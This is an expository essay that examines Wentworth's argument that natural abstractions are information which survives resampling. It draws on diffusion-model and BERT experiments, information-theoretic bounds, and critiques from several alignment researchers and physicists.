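Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, did this with 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, ten from each of its 1,000 classes. They varied the amount of noise from none at time 0 to pure noise at time T. They then fed each original and its restored version to an image classifier and measured how similar the classifier's activity was at every layer. The early layers respond to local details such as edges, and the last layer represents the class.

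With little noise, the details changed but the class stayed the same. Near T/2, the similarity in the last layer dropped sharply, which means the restored image usually belonged to a different class. The similarity in the early layers fell smoothly throughout, and beyond that point it was higher than in the last layer. In one example, a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears. In another, a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

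The result at low noise supports Wentworth's argument. The diffusion model had no class labels, yet it restored the right class from an image whose details the noise had blurred, so the class must have been recoverable from what remained. The class stays recoverable until a large part of the image is damaged.

At high noise, details outlast the class, which looks like the opposite of what the argument predicts. Jonathan Ho and colleagues, who introduced this experiment in 2020, concluded from individual images that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features. Sclocchi and colleagues found that it can preserve small ones instead.

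But adding a lot of noise once is very different from adding a little many times. Resampling replaces a little of the system at a time and lets the rest repair the damage before the next update. A single large addition of noise can destroy most of the evidence about the class while traces of a few details happen to survive. Those traces could still disappear over many rounds. Sclocchi and colleagues restored each noisy image only once, so their experiment can't show whether the class would outlast the details. The natural test would be to add noise up to T/4, restore the image, and repeat this a hundred times.

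This procedure differs from Wentworth's in two other ways. The noise affects every pixel at once, and people chose the 1,000 classes that the classifier was trained to tell apart. Other features, such as whether a photograph was taken indoors, may have their own thresholds that this classifier would not reveal.

### Why the class disappears suddenly

To explain the threshold, Sclocchi and colleagues studied artificial data in which everything can be calculated. One symbol, the class, produces a pair of symbols, each of these produces another pair, and so on. After ten levels there are 1,024 symbols, which stand in for pixels. The alphabet has 32 symbols, and each can produce any of eight pairs that no other symbol can produce, so only 256 of the 1,024 two-symbol combinations ever occur.

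The unused pairs make it possible to correct errors. If noise damages one symbol, the result is often a pair that never occurs, and the neighbouring symbols help to identify the right one. Let p be the probability that someone who sees the noisy data gives to the correct symbol at one level. Averaged over random choices of the rules, the probability one level up is approximately

p′ = (p² + 0.0069(1 − p²)) / (p² + 0.25(1 − p²)).

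Here 0.25 is the share of conceivable pairs that occur, and 0.0069 accounts for lucky guesses. Applying the formula ten times takes us from the noisy symbols to the class.

| Levels up | Starting at 35% | Starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 25% |
| 2 | 41% | 21% |
| 4 | 54% | 14% |
| 6 | 74% | 6% |
| 8 | 90% | 3% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% |

Above a threshold of about 29%, each level is easier to identify than the one beneath it, while under the threshold each level is harder, until the guess about the class is no better than chance (1 in 32). The change is sharper when there are more levels. The probabilities for the lowest symbols, however, change smoothly with the noise.

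If more than half of all conceivable pairs occurred, the threshold would vanish, and in a very deep tree even slight noise would erase the class. The class therefore survives only because the data is redundant enough, which is the same idea as Wentworth's. But this theorem-like result is about artificial data with a built-in hierarchy, so it explains the photographs only to the extent that they have a similar structure.

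### Do words change together?

In a follow-up, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to text. They used a masked diffusion language model, in which missing words are the noise. They took 300 passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia articles, hid a random share of the tokens, and had the model fill them in. They did this 50 times for each passage and each share.

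With a perfect model, this would be block resampling with a randomly chosen block. It is therefore closer to Wentworth's procedure than adding noise to every pixel is, since the visible tokens are exactly right. For the same reason, some details can be expected to survive one round. If the model hides 60% of the tokens, the other 40% can't change. After five independent rounds, only about 1% of the tokens would never have been hidden.

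Instead of naming the features that survive, Sclocchi and colleagues measured whether tokens change together. Let σᵢ be +1 if token i changes and −1 if it stays the same, and let Cᵢⱼ be the covariance of σᵢ and σⱼ over repeated runs from one passage, averaged over passages. Then

susceptibility = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ.

If the tokens change independently, this equals 1. If they always change in blocks of five, it equals 5.

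Isolated words changed when few tokens were hidden, and clusters of words changed together when more were hidden. Both the susceptibility and the length of the clusters peaked when about 60% of the tokens were hidden, with correlations extending over seven or eight tokens. The clusters shrank again when still more tokens were hidden. Photographs showed a similar peak between 0.6T and 0.7T, somewhat later than the drop near T/2 in the earlier experiment.

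Correlations in the data don't produce such a peak by themselves. As a control, Sclocchi and colleagues used random fields in which nearby points are correlated but there is no hidden hierarchy. In these fields, the distance over which changes were correlated kept growing with the noise level, up to pure noise. The peak in real text is therefore some evidence for hidden variables that control several words at once.

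But seven or eight tokens is the length of a phrase, and an abstraction such as the topic of a passage should affect all 128 tokens. The susceptibility left out pairs more than about ten tokens apart, so it couldn't have detected a topic. The experiment also didn't identify what the words in a cluster had in common.

*Blink of an eye* (2025) gives a theory of sudden thresholds that also covers left-to-right language models. In these models, adding noise means cutting off the end of a text, and restoring the text means letting the model write a new ending. The theory doesn't assume a hierarchy or any particular form for the distribution, so a sudden threshold alone is weak evidence for a hierarchy.

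### Resampling sentences one word at a time

The experiment closest to Wentworth's procedure uses BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in hidden words. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) repeatedly hid one randomly chosen token of a sentence and had BERT replace it. The resulting sentences closely matched the vocabulary and grammar of the original body of text, and people rated them as more natural than sentences from other sampling methods.

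Yamakoshi and colleagues used their chains to produce typical sentences, but the same chains could also test Wentworth's argument if someone recorded how many sweeps the first sentence's topic, tense and exact words each lasted.

BERT learns each prediction separately, and nothing forces its predictions to agree. In any joint distribution, if rain makes an umbrella more likely, then an umbrella must make rain more likely, but BERT's predictions can violate this rule. There may therefore be no joint distribution whose conditionals match all of its predictions. The chain still settles into some long-run distribution, but the theorems that link survival to redundancy no longer apply exactly.

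Masked diffusion models, a more recent kind of language model, generate whole texts but are trained much like BERT, except that the share of hidden tokens varies at random (*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, 2026). To generate a text, the model starts with every token hidden, fills in a few, and repeats. In the standard version, according to *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a token never changes once the model has filled it in, so generating a text this way involves no resampling.

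Some newer versions do redraw tokens. *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) lets the model hide its earlier choices again and replace them once it has more context. *SemMask* (2026) describes models that keep high-confidence predictions and hide the uncertain ones. Both methods aim to correct mistakes, so they don't hide tokens at random. A high-confidence token may therefore last a long time just because the sampler never redraws it. Testing Wentworth's argument would require the same models to hide tokens at random.

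### What would count against the argument?

MNIST is the clearest case. After about seven sweeps, the sampler has redrawn nearly all of the 784 pixels. If the model generates convincing digits, but resampling erases the identity of the original digit about as quickly as the value of a single independent pixel, then resampling has failed to find the most obvious abstraction in the data.

It would be just as bad if too much survived. Suppose the experiment starts from 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, and a classifier tries to guess which image a chain started from. It will be right one time in 1,000 if nothing survives, and one time in 100 if only the digit survives. If handwriting style survives too, its accuracy would be somewhat higher. But if the classifier is still right half the time after thousands of sweeps, the chain has kept most of what distinguishes one image from another. Unlike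 the ImageNet experiment, this test would also detect surviving features that people have no name for.

A third unfavourable result would be a smooth range of lifetimes, which would leave no natural time to stop resampling. Stroke thickness would fade a little before slant, slant a little before the shape of a loop, and the loop a little before the digit.

The result most damaging to the resampling argument would be that equally good models preserve different information. Suppose two networks trained on the same images generated equally convincing digits, but one preserved which digit it was for thousands of sweeps and the other preserved only the slant. The surviving information would then depend on the models' small errors, and there would be little reason to expect different minds to share it.

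## What does the argument show about natural abstraction?

Wentworth hoped to show that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, would arrive at roughly the same concepts. Reaching that conclusion from the fact that certain information survives resampling takes several steps, and some have much better support than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Information survives single-variable resampling exactly when it is weakly redundant | Proved for finite systems |
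| Any model that explains why the variables depend on one another contains this information | Proved, with a bound on the error |
| Distant parts are independent given this information | Proved for tail information, false in some finite systems |
| The information fits into a small summary | Argued from examples in physics, and disputed |
| Other minds divide the world into the same variables and make the same predictions about them | Assumed |
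| Other minds can extract the information in a usable form | Assumed |
| The concepts of people and trained networks are functions of this information | An empirical claim with little direct evidence |

### What every model has to contain

The second step connects resampling with translation between minds. The translation theorem in *Natural latents* requires strong redundancy, while surviving single-variable resampling requires only weak redundancy. A similar result still holds. Let M be a mediator and f any function of the variables. Then

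H(f | M) ≤ Σᵢ H(f | all variables except Xᵢ).

To see why, suppose someone knows M and then learns the variables one at a time. Since the variables are independent given M, this person learns at least as much about f from Xᵢ if it comes last as if it comes earlier. If it comes last, they can learn at most what was still uncertain about f after the other variables. Adding up these amounts for all the variables gives the bound.

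The right side is zero for information that survives exactly. For the sign of the cold magnet with 1,000 spins, it is less than 10⁻⁴⁰ bits. Any model that makes those spins independent must therefore include a variable that reveals whether the magnet is mostly up or mostly down, even if the person who built the model has never heard of magnetisation.

The bound is much weaker for quantities that drift. Take 1,000 tosses of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and let f be whether more than half are heads. Deleting a toss leaves f uncertain only if exactly 500 of the other 999 are heads, which has probability 1/1,000. Summed over all 1,000 tosses, the right side of the bound is about one bit, which is all the entropy f has. Grouping the tosses into a few large batches gives a stronger bound.

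Both results apply only to minds whose models make the variables independent. Someone who has noticed that a few neighbouring spins tend to agree could predict those spins fairly well without a variable for the sign of the whole magnet.

### Whose distribution?

A real gear is in one definite state, but the sampler redraws its patches from a probability distribution. In the comments on *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Leon Lang pointed out that the universe probably contains no actual randomness, so the distribution must describe what some observer knows. An observer with different knowledge would redraw the patches differently, and different information might survive. This seems to undermine the hope that the abstractions are natural.

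Wentworth comes closest to answering this with his "God's eye" model of the whole system. The model does not depend on an individual observer, but if it specified the exact state of every atom, it would have no uncertainty, and no information would survive resampling. Someone therefore has to choose what the model leaves uncertain.

A better reply is that the choice often makes no difference. In *The Plan 2025 Update*, Wentworth returned to the gas in a box and argued that its energy, volume and number of particles are the right summary for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. In ordinary air, a molecule collides about seven billion times a second, and each collision multiplies a small error in an observer's knowledge of its direction by a few hundred. An observer who knew the directions to 30 decimal places would lose track of them in about two nanoseconds, and another 30 decimal places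 would add only about two nanoseconds more.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a sceptical review of Wentworth's mathematics, but he shares this hope. He wrote that between understanding thermodynamics and simulating every molecule perfectly, extra intelligence does almost nothing to improve predictions of a molecule's velocity. This is a strong reply to Lang for gases, but it relies on chaos, not resampling.

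In a later conversation, Wentworth agreed that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can perceive. Two agents with different senses make different observations, so they may need different summaries. He expects capable agents to overcome these differences, much as humans built thermal cameras to detect infrared light they can't see. He also thinks that learning about the world in general helps with many goals, and that a general intelligence can learn almost any natural abstraction once it needs to. One reader objected that a new concept may depend on a long series of earlier ones, each building on the last, and that two agents with different goals may never develop the same series.

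Existing AI systems don't settle whether abstractions depend on the observer. *Natural latents* cites evidence that people can recognise many concepts inside neural networks and that different networks develop similar internal representations. But these networks mostly learned from photographs and text that people produced, so their information about the world comes at the same scale and through the same instruments as ours. We would expect their representations to resemble our concepts and each other even if abstractions depend on the observer.

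### Which variables?

Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of a marker, with each side equally likely. If we record their two positions, either one reveals the side, so the side survives resampling. Chan and colleagues pointed out that we could equally well record the centre of mass and the separation, as physicists often do. Because the separation doesn't reveal the side, redrawing the centre of mass once puts the pair on a random side, and the information about the original side is lost.

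Wentworth answered that the structure of the physical world strongly favours one way of dividing it into variables. Things interact with their neighbours, so each variable should describe one small patch of space and time rather than mix the states of distant patches. We can describe the state within a patch however we like, because redrawing the whole patch has the same effect under any one-to-one encoding of its state.

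The physicist Jess Riedel faces the same problem in quantum mechanics when working out how to divide a quantum state into branches that behave classically, using information recorded in many separate places. The division also depends on the choice of variables, which Riedel and several others base on locality in space. Any operation within a patch of space should leave the branches unchanged, but operations that mix patches may alter them. The agreement is encouraging because locality is one of the most basic facts in physics.

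Erik Jenner, one of Wentworth's reviewers, was not convinced. He thought the centre of mass was a very reasonable variable, even though it combines particles that may be far apart. He also worried that many overlapping local changes could add up to a global one.

A row of 1,000 coins that all show the same face illustrates his second worry. We can describe the row by the first coin and, for each later coin, whether it matches the one before. Each new variable depends on at most two adjacent coins. But 999 of them always have the value "matches", and only the first contains the shared bit, so a single redraw of that variable erases it. Video files similarly store many frames as changes from other frames. Wentworth could insist on using the coins themselves, since each occupies its own patch of space. That works for a physicist with access to the patches, but a mind that receives only the compressed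 file would first have to discover the patches.

Locality also doesn't explain where objects come from. Lang noted that each variable in the pencil example is already a pencil, which is a high-level object. Soares had a similar worry that defining "window" by what the other windows reveal about a missing one seems to require already having the concept. Using patches of space avoids this circularity but makes the problem harder, because pencils move and a sampler that redraws a patch of desk needn't put a pencil there. A general fact might survive instead, such as the fact that thin painted wooden sticks contain graphite. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* leaves this kind of case for later work.

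### How far away, and for how long?

Chan and colleagues argued that most useful abstractions apply at finite distances, while Wentworth's theorems concerned infinite ones. They used the example of a gear, whose speed of rotation is visible to a person across the room but not to an observer in another galaxy. Even at the nearest star, a telescope with a mirror of one square metre would receive only about one photon from a sunlit gear every few tens of millions of years, too few to show how fast it is turning.

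Soares ran into the same difficulty when he tried to understand one of Wentworth's theorems through small examples. The theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, and he found a case in which the mutual information in the infinite limit differed from the limit of the finite values. He could not see what the theorem implied about windows, since there are only finitely many. He also objected that Wentworth's extension of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes that a small summary exists, which is what needs explaining. Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap, and later said that finite systems had turned out harder than he expected.

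Natural latents are his main answer. They allow errors and need only a few variables, but someone still has to choose which places to compare, and that choice affects what counts as natural. Rotation speed is natural over the two halves of a gear, which share it, but not over half a gear and a patch of a distant galaxy.

Wentworth also described to Chan and colleagues a way to look for abstractions at a finite scale. The method starts with a target Y and a set of n variables that carry information about it. It removes the variables one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss can't exceed H(Y), the entropy of Y, so at some step the largest possible loss is at most H(Y)/n. Removing any single remaining variable would then lose little information, so the remaining information about Y is weakly redundant. For example, if Y has 10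 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, some removal loses at most 0.01 bits. But the guarantee is weak, because the remaining variables may carry no information about Y by then.

### Information that nobody can decode

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to compute one variable from another. Chan and colleagues illustrated this with a one-way permutation, a scrambling rule that is easy to apply but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to undo. Let X₁ be a random 128-bit message and X₂ its scrambled form. Each determines the other, so all 128 bits survive resampling, and the message is a perfect natural latent. If Alice thinks in terms of the message and Bob in terms of the scrambled version, the theorem correctly implies that her latent is a function of his. But if Bob had to recover the message by trying every possibility, at a billion billion per second, it could take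 him about ten trillion years.

This matters because the hope for AI alignment is that people could find familiar concepts inside a machine and use them. Wentworth agreed with the objection at once and said in 2023 that it was his main focus. *The Plan 2025 Update* still lists the question of which representations are natural as unsolved.

A network may also be unable to learn the information. A commenter on that update argued that training by small improvements works only if a partial solution helps. Parity is the standard example of a problem where partial solutions don't help. If the answer depends on whether a hidden set of bits contains an even number of ones, a guess that leaves out one of those bits is no better than chance. The number of training steps then grows exponentially with the size of the set. A quantity can therefore survive resampling perfectly but never become a concept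 in a network trained this way.

### Resampling and physical time

Resampling imitates a physical process in only some systems. Redrawing one spin at a time is a standard model of a magnet exchanging heat with its surroundings. But the elastic balls exchange energy when they collide, whereas resampling them one at a time leaves their speeds unchanged.

Redundancy at one moment and persistence over time are also different properties. When a traffic light turns red on a wet night, many patches of road reflect the colour. The colour is therefore redundant in a snapshot of the street and would survive a great deal of resampling, even though the light turns green half a minute later. A scratch on a stone, by contrast, may last a thousand years, but nothing else in a snapshot reveals it, so the first redraw erases it.

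We could include many moments among the variables, so that we could infer today's scratch from the stone's state yesterday and tomorrow. But if the physics is deterministic and the variables are exact, each moment determines the next, and resampling loses almost no information. Resampling can separate the scratch from the motion of the stone's atoms only if some imprecision is introduced.

Riedel suggested comparing Wentworth's abstractions with the variables physicists use to describe fluids, such as temperature, pressure and momentum. These are important because they reflect quantities conserved over time, not just under resampling. Riedel thought their most useful feature was that they obey closed equations, so their present values are enough to predict their future ones. For example, the temperatures along an insulated metal rod predict its later temperatures, without tracking individual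 atoms. Most other variables we could define for the rod lack this property, because their future depends on details they leave out. A variable that survives resampling doesn't necessarily obey a closed equation either, and *The Plan 2025 Update* lists high-level laws as another open problem.

In *Redundancy from Subsystem Thermalization*, Cao and Nussinov (2026) studied when redundant information lasts in physical time. They considered one qubit, the simplest quantum system, and an environment of many other qubits. An interaction first imprints the qubit's state on the whole environment, so small groups of environment qubits reveal it. The environment then evolves chaotically by itself until each small part looks like part of a system in thermal equilibrium.

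In one version, both possible states of the qubit leave the environment with the same energy density. The copies then disappear, and in the long run no group containing less than half of the environment reveals anything about the qubit. In another version, the interaction acts along a different axis and the two energy densities differ. Small groups then continue to reveal the state, because their energy depends on it. If the difference is halved, a group has to be about four times as large to reveal the state. Cao and Nussinov show that the second outcome is typical, since a randomly chosen axis gives different energy densities with probability one. Their general proof assumes that energy fluctuates in a particular way within small parts of the environment.

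The setting is quantum and the main argument doesn't involve resampling, but the first version shows that information can be present in many places at once and still vanish from all of them. The second version supports Wentworth's view of the gas, since a conserved quantity carries the information that lasts. Cao and Nussinov add that imprinting the state in this way is unusual, because one small system has to affect an enormous number of others.

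### Judging models by their predictions

Wentworth's "God's eye" remark was a reply to Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, who doubted that resampling was needed. Byrnes proposed instead that abstractions are ingredients of models that predict well. Someone who has watched a few gears has an ingredient like "rigid rotation plus small vibrations", tries it on the next object that seems to fit, and keeps it if it works. "It is night-time" and "illegal" can also be ingredients, although neither has a particular location.

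Judging models by their predictions and their complexity has a clear advantage for obscure quantities. In the magnet with hidden signs, the list of signs takes 1,000 bits to write down. Together, the list and the surviving bit predict each spin with 93% accuracy, which saves about 630 bits each time someone records a state of the magnet. Using the list therefore takes more bits overall for one state, but fewer for two or more. This gives a reason to ignore the list until there is a second state to record, whereas under resampling the bit has the same lifetime however many states are recorded.

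Wentworth regards Byrnes's approach as the inverse of his own, since Byrnes looks for models that fit the abstractions instead of abstractions within a given model. The two approaches are related, because a simple model can make many correct predictions only if the things it predicts contain redundant information. But Byrnes's criterion depends on what someone wants to predict and which models they can run, so it doesn't by itself imply that different minds would agree. It does explain why a mind would find a concept worth having, which survival under resampling doesn't explain.

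### Three, noise and a mixture

One reader tested the redundancy criterion on the number three, using a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor. We can't tell from any one of these objects how many there are, and if we remove one, we can't tell from the other two that it was there. We can infer the number when there are many similar groups. Most clover leaves have three leaflets, for example, so we can infer the number for a missing leaf from the rest. But counting leaflets doesn't help us predict that many traffic lights have three lamps. Clover leaves and traffic lights share no information about the number three, even though both are examples of it and any mind that can count would presumably have the concept. Wentworth expects that the theory will have to be extended beyond mutual information to cover mathematical concepts.

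Another reader asked about blobs of random noise, which seem to form a natural category even though the particles in one can't be used to predict those in another. Wentworth replied that if the blobs share an average or a spread, that is the abstract information, and if they share nothing, a blob isn't a natural abstraction in this theory. Information may also be redundant within a single blob, as it is in static on an old television. You can tell from one half of the screen that the other half will show static rather than a picture, even though you can't predict its individual dots. "This is static" is therefore redundant within a single screen, provided that it was uncertain under the sampler's prior.

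Resampling can't distinguish natural quantities from mixtures of them. A gear's temperature T and rotation speed ω both survive many rounds of resampling, so any function of them does too, including ω²√T. The pair (ω, T) also contains exactly the same information as the pair (ωT, ω/T), so resampling can't favor one pair over the other. Chan and colleagues used such products to show that redundant quantities needn't be natural abstractions.

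Other criteria can distinguish speed and temperature from their product. *The Plan 2025 Update* suggests looking for components of a summary that are natural over different physical parts of a system. If a gear drives a cool shaft and sits in warm oil, the shaft shares its speed and the oil shares its temperature, but neither alone is enough to determine the product. Riedel's closed equations also help, because the product's current value doesn't determine its later value. A fast gear at room temperature and a slower, hotter one may have the same product now, but the hot gear will cool, so the products will differ an hour later.

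Surviving resampling is therefore at most a necessary condition for being a natural abstraction, and the example of the number three suggests that it is necessary only for concepts about physical things. A great many quantities meet this condition. Soares expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will also include many other abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals will determine which ones it uses. For example, a glazier might remember the thickness of a window's glass while a burglar remembers the position of its latch, although each fact is recorded in a great many atoms.
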